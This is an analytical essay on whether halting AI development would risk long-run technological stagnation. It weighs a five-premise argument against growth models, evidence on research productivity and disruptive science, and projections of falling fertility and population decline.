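# Technological stagnation as a catastrophic risk of halting AI development

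## The argument that halting AI risks stagnation

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology and living standards stop improving, or improve very slowly. It differs from collapse, in which they decline sharply. Some economists and philosophers expect stagnation in the coming centuries because new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of potential researchers will probably start to shrink. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the research people do, might take over the search for ideas. People who expect stagnation and think AI could take over this search have a reason to worry about an AI halt, which would stop the development of AI more capable than what exists, by law, treaty or agreement.

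In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the idea that halting AI development is safe. Without superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, he writes, 170,000 people still die every day, and humanity still faces other threats to its survival, which may well grow. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He also reports the views of people who want a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI because they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, and others think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's sort of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

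*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast an AI laboratory should move. In its model, a pause removes the danger of taking further steps but leaves the danger of staying at the current level, which builds up month by month. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how large the remaining danger is and whether a halt brings anything worse than waiting.

Much of Bostrom's case concerns people who die while waiting for advanced AI, and it would hold even if economic growth never slowed. The stagnation argument is separate and has more steps.

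### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Without advanced AI, growth in technology and living standards will fade.
2. Advanced AI is the main escape from that.
3. Lasting stagnation is a catastrophe, either because it raises the risk of other disasters or because it is a catastrophic loss in itself.
4. An AI halt would last long enough to matter.
5. The loss would not be recovered afterwards.

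If all five hold, a halt is a catastrophic risk of its own, to set against the risk that its supporters hope to prevent.

The argument depends on several premises, and it weakens if any of them is false. If growth would continue without advanced AI, a halt would forgo the extra growth from AI but would not cause stagnation. If growth would fade but higher birth rates or better education could revive it, a halt would remove only one of several remedies. If long stagnation would be a disappointment rather than a catastrophe, the same is true of the worst result of a halt. If the halt ends after a few years, stagnation, which develops over generations, will have hardly begun. And if civilisation could later resume its progress, the halt would only have delayed it.

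Lost time can matter enormously to the people alive during it, but it may matter surprisingly little on the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of all possible future people. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom once concluded in a utilitarian framework that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5.

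The meaning of that premise also depends on how premise 3 is read. If stagnation is a catastrophe in itself, the premise requires that the lost progress never be recovered. If stagnation is bad because it leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as nuclear war, progress may well resume after the halt, but whatever a war destroyed in the meantime would be lost permanently. On this second reading, even a temporary stagnation could do permanent harm, though a short one adds only a little exposure.

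Five premises can each be likely and still be unlikely to all hold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a probability of 0.7, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The conclusion would probably be false, but a 17 percent chance of losing most of humanity's future would still be a huge risk by any ordinary standard. Opponents of a halt therefore do not have to show that it would lead to stagnation, only that the chance is large enough to matter when compared with the danger from AI.

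Proponents of the argument cannot weaken its premises and still conclude that a halt risks catastrophe. It is much easier to believe that growth will slow somewhat, AI would help, slow growth is unfortunate, a halt might last some years, and part of the loss would linger. Together, these weaker premises show only that a halt would do some harm. Few supporters of a halt need to deny this, since they think the harm is worth accepting.

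One part of the argument comes from a magazine essay that Aschenbrenner wrote while at Columbia University, presented in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*. Marginal Revolution published an excerpt in October 2020 as *Stagnation is the real risk*. In the essay, he argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", because richer societies spend more on protecting themselves. This is the danger version of premise 3. The essay is about growth in general, and it lists rogue AI among the hazards that new technology may bring, along with engineered pathogens and extreme climate change.

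The philosopher William MacAskill supplied premises 1 and 2 in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asked readers to imagine that all the world's new technology came from Switzerland, in which case progress would be very slow. He wrote that with a shrinking population and harder problems, "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland" (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). Discussing a way out of stagnation, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the limited supply of human research labour keeps technology advancing at its present pace, and that it could advance much faster if AI did the research.

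But MacAskill's views give little support to premise 5. He thought stagnation could plausibly last hundreds or thousands of years but was unlikely to last forever. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Will MacAskill*, he argued that if only one of thousands of societies grows, it eventually becomes the whole economy.

A 2025 forum essay was less cautious. It argued that a future without advanced AI would mean perpetual stagnation, that this would be an existential catastrophe, and that a pause therefore carries its own risk. An existential catastrophe is usually defined as human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The essay asserted that the stagnation would be permanent without offering a growth model, and it gave no estimate of how long a pause would last, although these are the two points where its argument most needs support.

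In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) argued that MacAskill overestimates the risk from stagnation and underestimates the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Where growth comes from

Premises 1 and 2 rest on a theory of growth that starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every factory in the world can use the tractor's design at once. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per head. A country of ten million can use the same medicines and engines as a country of a billion.

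The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reduces this to a model with only people and ideas in it. Output rises in proportion to the number of people, and it also rises with the stock of ideas, so output per person depends on ideas alone. New ideas arrive according to an idea production equation:

growth of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, and its growth is a proportional rate, such as 1 percent a year. N is research effort, which in Jones's simplified version is the whole population, because everybody has ideas while working. The constant α sets the scale.

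The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number multiplies output by only about 1.7, because some researchers pursue the same discovery.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the stock grows. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, each doubling of the stock halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

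A worked case shows why population matters so much. Let λ and β both be 1, and start with ideas growing at 1 percent a year. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and Jones's calibrations put β higher.)

| Research effort | What happens to the stock of ideas |
|---|---|
| Grows 1 percent a year | Doubles about every 70 years, indefinitely |
| Stays constant | Doubles after 100 years, again after 200 more, then after 400 more |
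| Shrinks 1 percent a year | Creeps towards twice its starting level and never gets there |

With β above zero, steady growth requires ever more research effort. The growth rate stays constant only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β, so ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If effort stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. If effort shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a limit.

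Economists can't count ideas, so they usually measure technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory makes 2 percent more than last year with the same staff and machines, its TFP has risen 2 percent. The measure is imperfect because better management or a change in regulation can also affect TFP. Research productivity is TFP growth per unit of research effort. When β is above zero, research productivity falls as the stock of ideas rises.

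Research effort depends on the size of the population and the fraction of people who do research, a simple model that MacAskill defended on the Dwarkesh Podcast. That fraction can rise for a long time, but in practice it must stop far short of 100 percent, so research effort must eventually rise or fall with population.

Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman, slightly above two, that keeps a population constant without migration. Even a modest shortfall can have large effects. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 that put Japan's fertility rate at 1.4. If that rate persisted, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before it. Since ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all the countries producing them, so one shrinking country does not cause stagnation by itself.

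In economic terms, premise 2 is that advanced AI increases N in the equation. A program that does a researcher's job adds to research effort without adding to the population, and people can run many copies of it.

The equation describes what follows if research effort shrinks. In a passage that Schliesser quotes from an earlier version of the paper, Jones wrote that the results "are not a forecast" and listed developments that could prevent them. These included AI, death rates falling to zero, and high-fertility groups coming to make up more of the population. Schliesser adds that much more of the world could be educated to Swiss levels, an option he thinks both Jones and MacAskill neglect. In the equation, this would raise N until there was no one left to educate. It could delay stagnation considerably, but it would not remove the ceiling if the population kept shrinking.

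### Degrees of stagnation

People use "stagnation" for several different futures, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Slower growth is the mildest form of stagnation. Technology keeps improving, but less quickly. The familiar example is the decline in productivity growth over the past half century. In the model, if the population stays constant, living standards keep rising without limit, but at an ever lower rate.

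On a plateau, living standards stop rising. In the Greek city-states, they rose between about 800 and 300 BC and then leveled off for the next couple of centuries, under Macedonian and later Roman rule. The model yields a plateau only when research effort shrinks, so a slowdown alone does not show that one is coming.

Gradual decline means a society loses techniques it once had. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years. The idea production equation cannot produce such a decline, because it has no term for lost knowledge. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole, which seems right as long as many large societies keep copies of what they know.

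Collapse is a sharp fall, such as one caused by a nuclear war that wrecked industry across most of the world. It could happen to a growing civilisation as easily as to a stagnant one. The stagnation argument involves collapse only because stagnation might make it more likely.

None of these labels specifies how long stagnation lasts. Stagnation is permanent if civilisation never recovers from it and so never reaches the technology it could have reached. A three-century plateau followed by renewed growth would be a long misfortune, but it would not count as permanent stagnation.

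### Kinds of halt

"Halt" is just as elastic, and the plausibility of premise 4 depends on which kind is on the table.

An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* recounts. If AI development resumed afterwards at its old pace, the main effect would be to delay later progress by half a year. Anyone who argues that such a pause would cause permanent stagnation has to assume it would last longer than planned.

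A conditional halt ends when the world meets some test. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes, asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Nobody knows how long that would take, and it could be five years or a century. If the test proved impossible to pass, the halt would be permanent.

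A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. The stagnation argument fits this kind of ban best, because premise 4 is true by definition for as long as governments enforce it. Fewer people support a permanent ban than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

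## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Premise 1 is much easier to defend if β, the exponent that measures how much harder it gets to find ideas, is well above zero, because growth then fades even if the number of researchers stays constant.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It uses an identity in which a technology's growth rate equals the number of people researching it times their research productivity, meaning the growth that each of them produces. Growth rates are fairly easy to observe, but researchers are harder to count, because some are much better than others and many use expensive equipment. The paper therefore divides total research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, so a chemist paid twice that wage counts as two.

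Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" For about half a century, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a steady growth rate of roughly 35 percent a year known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up that rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, or growth per researcher, fell by a factor of more than 18.

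They repeated the exercise for crops, medicine and the whole US economy:

| What researchers were improving | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 7 to 11 years |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Years of life saved from cancer, 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.7% | 12 to 116 years |
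| US total factor productivity, since the 1930s | about 5% | about 13 years |

The range for corn depends on whether one counts only research on better seeds or also research on protecting crops. For cancer, the lower figure counts every scientific publication on the disease as research effort, while the higher one counts only publications on clinical trials. The gap is so large that someone who preferred to count every publication could reasonably say that cancer research has barely become less productive.

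Bloom and colleagues found that, across the whole economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The two factors differ because growth slowed by nearly half. *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the average fall in research productivity at 5.3 percent a year. At that rate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth in GDP per person constant.

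Research productivity can fall fast even when β is low. Chips had one of the fastest falls in the table, but they also improved by a factor of more than a million. If λ is 1 and growth is steady, β is roughly the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, research effort grew around three times as fast as TFP, so β is about 3. Relative to the progress made, chips are among the easiest things to keep improving, and stagnation would be a small risk if the whole economy behaved like them.

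### The price of steady growth

The λ of 1 in that calculation assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Jones reports a second pair of values from the same research, λ = 0.75 and β ≈ 2, which allows for some duplication. Since ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, the effort needed for steady TFP growth of 1 percent a year is:

1% × 2 / 0.75 ≈ 2.7% a year

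Research effort must grow by 2.7 percent a year indefinitely, doubling every 26 years. Sustaining 2 percent TFP growth would require research effort to grow by 5.3 percent a year, doubling every 13 years. The 2.7 percent and 13-year figures are therefore roughly consistent, and differ mainly because they are based on different targets for TFP growth.

Suppose that the population is constant and, for illustration, that one worker in a hundred does research. If the number of researchers doubled every 26 years, the whole workforce would be doing research after a little over 170 years. The share would reach a more realistic ceiling of one in ten after about 86 years. Better schools and more research funding could sustain steady growth for several generations, but eventually the share must stop rising.

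Growth would continue after that point, but it would slow. With β at 2 and research effort frozen, TFP growth that starts at 1 percent a year falls to 0.5 percent after 50 years and 0.33 percent after 100. By then technology is about 1.7 times as productive as at the start, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 1 percent. The second century adds less than the first. The slowdown is gradual enough that people living through any one decade might not notice it.

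Much of past growth came from sources with ceilings like this one. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones broke down the growth of US GDP per person since the 1950s, about 2 percent a year, by cause. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points, and the growing share of people in work another 0.2. Better use of talent added 0.3, as many professions that had excluded most women and Black Americans became more open to them. The rising share of people doing research contributed 0.7, and population growth only 0.3.

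The population figure follows from the exponents. Jones calculates that, with either pair of values, output per person rises by about a third of a percent for each 1 percent increase in population, and the relevant population grew by about 1 percent a year. The other items on the list, which account for 1.7 of the 2 points, were one-off changes. Average schooling in the United States rose by roughly a year per decade for much of the twentieth century, but it can't keep rising at that rate, because people would eventually spend their whole working lives in school. Employment and research shares cannot exceed 100 percent, and once every talented person can enter the right profession, there are no more barriers to remove.

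This accounting is stronger evidence that growth will slow eventually than that it will slow soon. Americans are closer to some of these ceilings than people elsewhere, and they can use ideas discovered abroad. China's researchers have already added a great deal to world research effort, and India and Africa have many more talented people who never get the chance to do research. Growth that comes from recruiting them may last a long time, but it also can't be repeated.

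### Has progress already slowed?

If ideas have been getting harder to find for decades, some of the slowdown may already have happened. The economist Tyler Cowen popularised this view in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that Americans had lived off "low-hanging fruit", meaning free land, the easy applications of a few great technologies, and clever children who had never been to school and gained a lot from going, and that most of it was gone by the 1970s. He expected the stagnation to end eventually.

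Robert Gordon was gloomier in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the century after 1870 was special because its inventions changed almost everything about daily life, and that many of these changes, such as replacing horses with cars or bringing running water into homes, could happen only once. His figures for US TFP growth fit this story fairly well. Growth averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, then 0.6 percent until 1994. Computers and the internet raised it to 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004, but it fell to 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014.

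The slowdown began about fifty years ago across the advanced economies, not just in the United States, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk that disputes the usual explanation for it. Few economists deny that the slowdown happened, but they disagree about whether it happened because new ideas naturally become harder to find or because of something a government could fix, such as weak competition or rules that make it hard to build.

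More recent figures look better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of roughly 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI may well explain some of that growth, but output per hour can also rise without better technology, as when firms buy more machines for the same staff, or when sales grow and firms put off hiring, as many American firms did in 2025. Statisticians also revise quarterly estimates heavily. Even several good years would be weak evidence about the next fifty, because the revival that began in the mid-1990s convinced many people that the slow decades were over, and it lasted only about ten years.

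An upswing caused by AI could continue after a halt, because existing systems would stay in use and premise 1 only excludes *advanced* AI. If existing systems can raise productivity for decades while firms learn to use them, stagnation is further off than Gordon's numbers suggest. But if they give only one short-lived boost, his numbers are still a fair guide to growth after a halt.

### Objections to the measurement

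Whether research has become less productive depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentages, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is as much progress as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the research, asks why that should be the benchmark. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research has become far more productive.

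The idea production equation gives a way to judge how much this matters. When λ and β are both 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to the stock of ideas every year, and percentage growth slows only because the stock keeps getting bigger. A β of 1 therefore means that ideas are getting no harder to find in absolute terms. For chips, β is 0.2, far below 1, so the objection is right there. For the whole economy, β is well above 1. With β at 3, a doubling of TFP cuts the absolute gain per researcher to a quarter. Ideas in general have therefore become harder to find in both percentage and absolute terms, if one accepts TFP as a measure of ideas.

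The measure chosen for a particular technology can also be questionable. Farmers want profit, and may prefer a crop that needs less water or labour to one that yields more grain per acre. Slower progress in yields could then just mean that researchers were working on something else. An OECD review considers this possibility, but points to broader measures of technological progress in US agriculture, which also show a slowdown. Changes in climate and pests do not easily explain it. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews the chip data and complementary evidence from other researchers, and reaches the conclusion in the title. The "mostly" seems about right, given how much the cancer results vary.

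Measuring research effort by spending also has problems, but not all of them favour the critics. Dividing the budget by a wage counts money spent on a microscope as extra biologists. If a dollar now buys a much better microscope, real research effort has grown by more than the count suggests, and research productivity has fallen further. But some spending is not aimed at making much progress. The researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review mentions "me too" drugs, which are only slightly better than existing treatments but can win a market for their maker, and notes that basic research has become a smaller share of the total, partly because of government cuts. To the extent that these explain the fall in research productivity, people are looking for new ideas less, and the ideas are no harder to find than before.

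Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that ideas seem harder to find partly because the average ability of researchers has fallen. In 1930 few people did research, and those who did were presumably unusually good at it. As the profession grew, it took in people with less aptitude. The wage-based count should adjust for part of this decline, since weaker researchers tend to earn less, but only to the extent that pay reflects research talent.

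Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the measured growth in effort was dilution of this kind. Effort would then have grown twice as fast as technology instead of three times as fast, and β would be about 2 even with no duplication, which is still far from zero. The future effect of dilution depends on where new researchers come from. A country that keeps raising the share of its people in research will keep diluting its talent, so its headcount must grow as fast as before to sustain the same rate of technological progress. A world that educates more people and recruits the best of them would avoid this problem.

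### Ideas without growth

The most serious objection is that TFP growth per researcher has fallen for some reason other than ideas getting harder to find. The aggregate measure compares research spending with economic growth, but research raises growth only if researchers produce ideas and firms use those ideas to raise output. If firms have become worse at using ideas, measured research productivity will fall even if researchers are as inventive as ever.

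Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They used patents as their measure of ideas and followed all US firms' patents over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input rose. An extra 1 percent of research brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to, and patenting showed no systematic decline once they controlled for research inputs. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, the average growth of firms declined after controlling for their patents.

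A rising patent count does not necessarily mean more ideas, since firms file some patents to block rivals and changes in the law can make patents easier to get. But if patents had become less meaningful, they should do less for the firms that hold them, and Fort and colleagues found that the link between patenting and productivity growth did not weaken much. Patents might still bring growth to one firm at the expense of another, in which case a steady link within firms would be weak evidence about growth in the whole economy. On balance, these results make it considerably less certain that the difficulty of finding ideas is the main problem, but they do not overturn the evidence on chips or crops, where progress is measured physically and not by firms' sales.

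The essay in Asterisk takes a similar view and suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell. A better product earns its inventor less if customers never hear of it, or if they stay with an inferior supplier out of habit. Good firms then grow more slowly, and their ideas spread less.

On this account, part of premise 1 is wrong, because growth has slowed for reasons that governments might be able to address without AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, a think tank that studies the US economy, points out that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, the remedy is to add more researchers, including artificial ones. If the constraint is elsewhere, more researchers would help less. The findings of Fort and colleagues therefore count against the stagnation argument in two ways, since they suggest that stagnation is easier to cure by ordinary means than the argument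 assumes, and that AI would do less to cure it.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Citations provide a separate line of evidence. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (*Nature*, 2023), scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later scientists cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it made the earlier work unnecessary. It scores low if they cite both. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field examined.

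Even taken at face value, the fall in average disruptiveness that Park and colleagues found would not show that scientists are making fewer discoveries. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, and the average fell because scientists published many more ordinary ones. But the same number of breakthroughs from far more scientists would still be a fall in research productivity, which matters for growth and would fit the results of Bloom and colleagues quite well.

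Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline mostly comes from errors in the data. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing both that paper and its references, so even one citation gives the paper the highest possible score. Missing references were much more common in the records of older papers, so many of them looked maximally disruptive only because the database lacked their references. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared.

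Funk, Leahey and Park replied that a decline remains after accounting for these papers. The dispute is partly about how to do this, and an outsider can't easily settle it. Modern papers also have longer reference lists, so they are more likely to share a citation with something they built on. The index seems too fragile to support much of premise 1, but the premise hardly depends on it, because the case for a positive β rests on research effort and economic growth.

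### Costlier ideas and continued growth

There is good evidence that each new idea takes more research than it used to, even after allowing for the objections. But this does not imply that growth will stop. Research productivity in the United States fell 41-fold, yet living standards rose several times over because the country put far more people and money into research. Similarly, oil companies drilled the easiest wells first, but world production kept rising for more than a century afterwards because they drilled deeper and spent more.

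With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, each 1 percent of yearly growth in research effort supports about 0.4 percent of yearly TFP growth. If effort rises by 2.7 percent a year, TFP grows at a steady 1 percent a year, even as ideas get harder to find. If effort rises by 1 percent a year, TFP growth settles at around 0.4 percent, which is roughly what Gordon found for the decade to 2014. If effort stays flat, TFP growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero.

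The growing difficulty of finding new ideas can by itself support a forecast of slower growth, but a forecast of a plateau also needs a reason to think that research effort will fall. Effort would not fall just because the share of people doing research stopped rising or schooling stopped spreading. It would fall only if research were cut or the population shrank.

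## What population decline does to growth

The world's population is still growing, but it will probably start to shrink within the lifetime of today's children. The United Nations' *One in four people globally live in a country whose population has already peaked* (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent ten years before.

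Falling fertility is causing population decline. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that the average is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries. Using UN data, Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories whose population had peaked by 2026.

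All these figures come from the 2024 edition of the UN's projections. As of October 2026, the UN Population Division had not published a 2026 revision.

Some independent forecasters expect fewer people. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, has projected a population of 8.8 billion at the end of the century, which is still above today's. The Lancet's *Dramatic declines in global fertility rates set to transform global population patterns* (2024) summarises the institute's fertility forecasts, in which 155 of 204 countries are below replacement level by 2050 and 198 by 2100.

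The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the turning point is much closer. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating the trend that countries share from the trends specific to each. The shared trend peaked in 1978. The national trend points downwards in 219 countries and is levelling off in none.

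Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports more of the paper's figures. Because more children die young in poor countries, the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to replace its population, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick believe the actual rate is now roughly at that level. In 37 countries with recent data, women had about 1.65 million (9.3 percent) fewer babies than the UN had projected. The two economists expect the world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the UN projects.

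Long-run growth depends much more on where fertility settles than on whether the world is just above or just below replacement this year. UN projections assume that fertility will recover somewhat in countries where it is now very low, such as South Korea. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* quotes Fernández-Villaverde's objection that this "does not make a lot of sense". The UN's downward revisions give him some support, though a forecaster whose estimates were too high for ten years could still be right about the next eighty.

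He and Norrick guess that fertility will be near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. In the same concluding remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they say they do not know whether fertility will recover, and that AI or a change in the population's make-up could alter everything.

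Yearly fertility rates can mislead, because they drop when women postpone having children and rise again when those children are born. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore look at how many children the women of each generation have over their lifetimes. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They conclude that low fertility is likely to persist. That seems a fair reading, although few countries have had low fertility for more than two or three generations.

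### How fast a population shrinks

At a constant fertility of 1.5, with replacement at 2.1, each generation is 71 percent as large as the one before. If mothers are about 30 years older than their children on average, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year. The same calculation for other fertility rates gives:

| Births per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Yearly decline | Time to halve |
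|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.5% | 135 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1.2 | 57% | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.5% | 28 years |

The decline takes time to reach these speeds. A country that had high fertility until recently has many young adults and few old people, so births can exceed deaths for decades even when each woman has few children.

Once the decline begins, though, it is fast by historical standards. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov found that if world fertility converged to about 1.5, the European level at the time, there would be 2.3 to 2.9 billion people by 2200. Similarly, a population of 10.3 billion that shrank by 1.1 percent a year from 2085 would number about 2.8 billion in 2200.

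Few demographers project beyond 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), later published in PLoS ONE, does so for two scenarios, one in which fertility stays below replacement and one in which it recovers. If women keep having fewer than two children on average, the population keeps shrinking, even if that average stays constant. The newsletter writer asator, in *Immer weniger Babies*, reports a projection from Geruso and Spears's 2026 article in which births fall from a peak of 146 million a year in 2012 to 16 million by 2300.

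In *With a Whimper* (2023), Spears and Geruso told philosophers who study the far future that the fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink humanity faster, and to lower levels, than most people realise. Their book *After the Spike* (2025) makes the case to general readers and argues that more people means a better quality of life for everyone. Nater disputes this on behalf of Population Connection in *Population collapse?* (2025). The growth model makes Spears and Geruso's claim precise enough to check.

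### Why knowledge approaches a ceiling

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones lets the population shrink at a constant rate η (the Greek letter eta). If N₀ is the starting population, N₀ · e^(−ηt) people remain after t years. When η is 1 percent, 37 percent of the people remain after a century and 14 percent after two. Putting this into the idea production equation gives:

growth of A = α · N₀^λ · e^(−ληt) · A^(−β)

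In the simplest case, ideas do not get harder to find (β is zero) and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ is 1). The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to population. If population shrinks by 1 percent a year and knowledge grows by 1 percent in the first year, knowledge grows by about 0.99 percent in the second, 0.98 percent in the third, and so on. The sum of these yearly rates is finite. It equals the initial growth rate divided by the rate of population decline (η), or 100 percentage points in this example. Because growth compounds, knowledge never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level.

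If β is above zero, growth slows for two reasons at once. Fewer people are looking for ideas, and each idea takes more work than the last. The ceiling is therefore lower. For this case, Jones derives the income per person that the economy approaches but never quite reaches:

y\*/y₀ = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ), with γ = λσ/β

The symbols mean:

- y₀ is income per person when the decline begins, and y\* is the level it approaches.
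- g is the yearly growth rate of income per person when the decline begins.
- η is the yearly rate at which the population shrinks.
- λ is the exponent for duplicated research, and β is the exponent for how much harder ideas get to find.
- σ is the percentage by which output per person rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Jones sets it to 1.
- γ combines the other three. It is the long-run percentage gain in income per person from a 1 percent larger population, and both of Jones's pairs of values put it at about a third.

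In Jones's example, income per person is growing by 1 percent a year when the population starts to shrink by 1 percent a year, so g/η is 1. With λ = 1 and β = 3, γ is one third, and:

y\*/y₀ = (1 + 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, γ is 0.375, and:

y\*/y₀ = (1 + 2.67)^(1/2) ≈ 1.9

Income per person therefore ends up about 60 to 90 percent above its starting level, compared with about 170 percent if ideas do not get harder to find. If growth had slowed to 0.5 percent when the population began to shrink, the remaining gain would be only about 35 to 55 percent.

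Jones also calculates how long knowledge takes to rise halfway to its ceiling. He reports 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find and around 250 years if they do not. However, his formula gives these half-lives for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, the rate he uses for the income figures, it gives about 49, 73 and 97 years:

| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.75, β = 2 | λ = 1, β = 0 |
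|---|---|---|---|
| Final income, population falling 1% a year | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Years to get halfway | 49 | 73 | 97 |
| Final income, population falling 0.5% a year | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Years to get halfway | 86 | 133 | 252 |

A population decline of 0.5 percent a year corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.8, and a decline of 1 percent to a little over 1.5. This difference in family size would be hard to notice in daily life, but it considerably changes the final level of income, and it changes the time taken to reach that level even more.

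### A slow fade

Nobody in this model is poorer than their grandparents. Living standards rise towards a plateau well above today's level, while ever fewer people are alive to enjoy them. (How bad it is that the others never exist depends on one's moral view.) To see how much of the slowdown comes from the shrinking population, one can compare it with a population that stays constant, using λ = 0.75, β = 2 and initial growth of 1 percent in both cases:

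| Years from the start | Income per person, constant population | Income per person, population falling 1% a year | Share of the population left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 37% |
| 200 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times | 14% |
| 500 | 3.3 times | 1.9 times | 0.7% |

After a century of decline, people are only about 10 percent poorer than they would have been with a constant population. Most of the slowdown by then comes from ideas getting harder to find, which would have happened with a constant population too. The gap grows to about 22 percent after two centuries and 43 percent after five.

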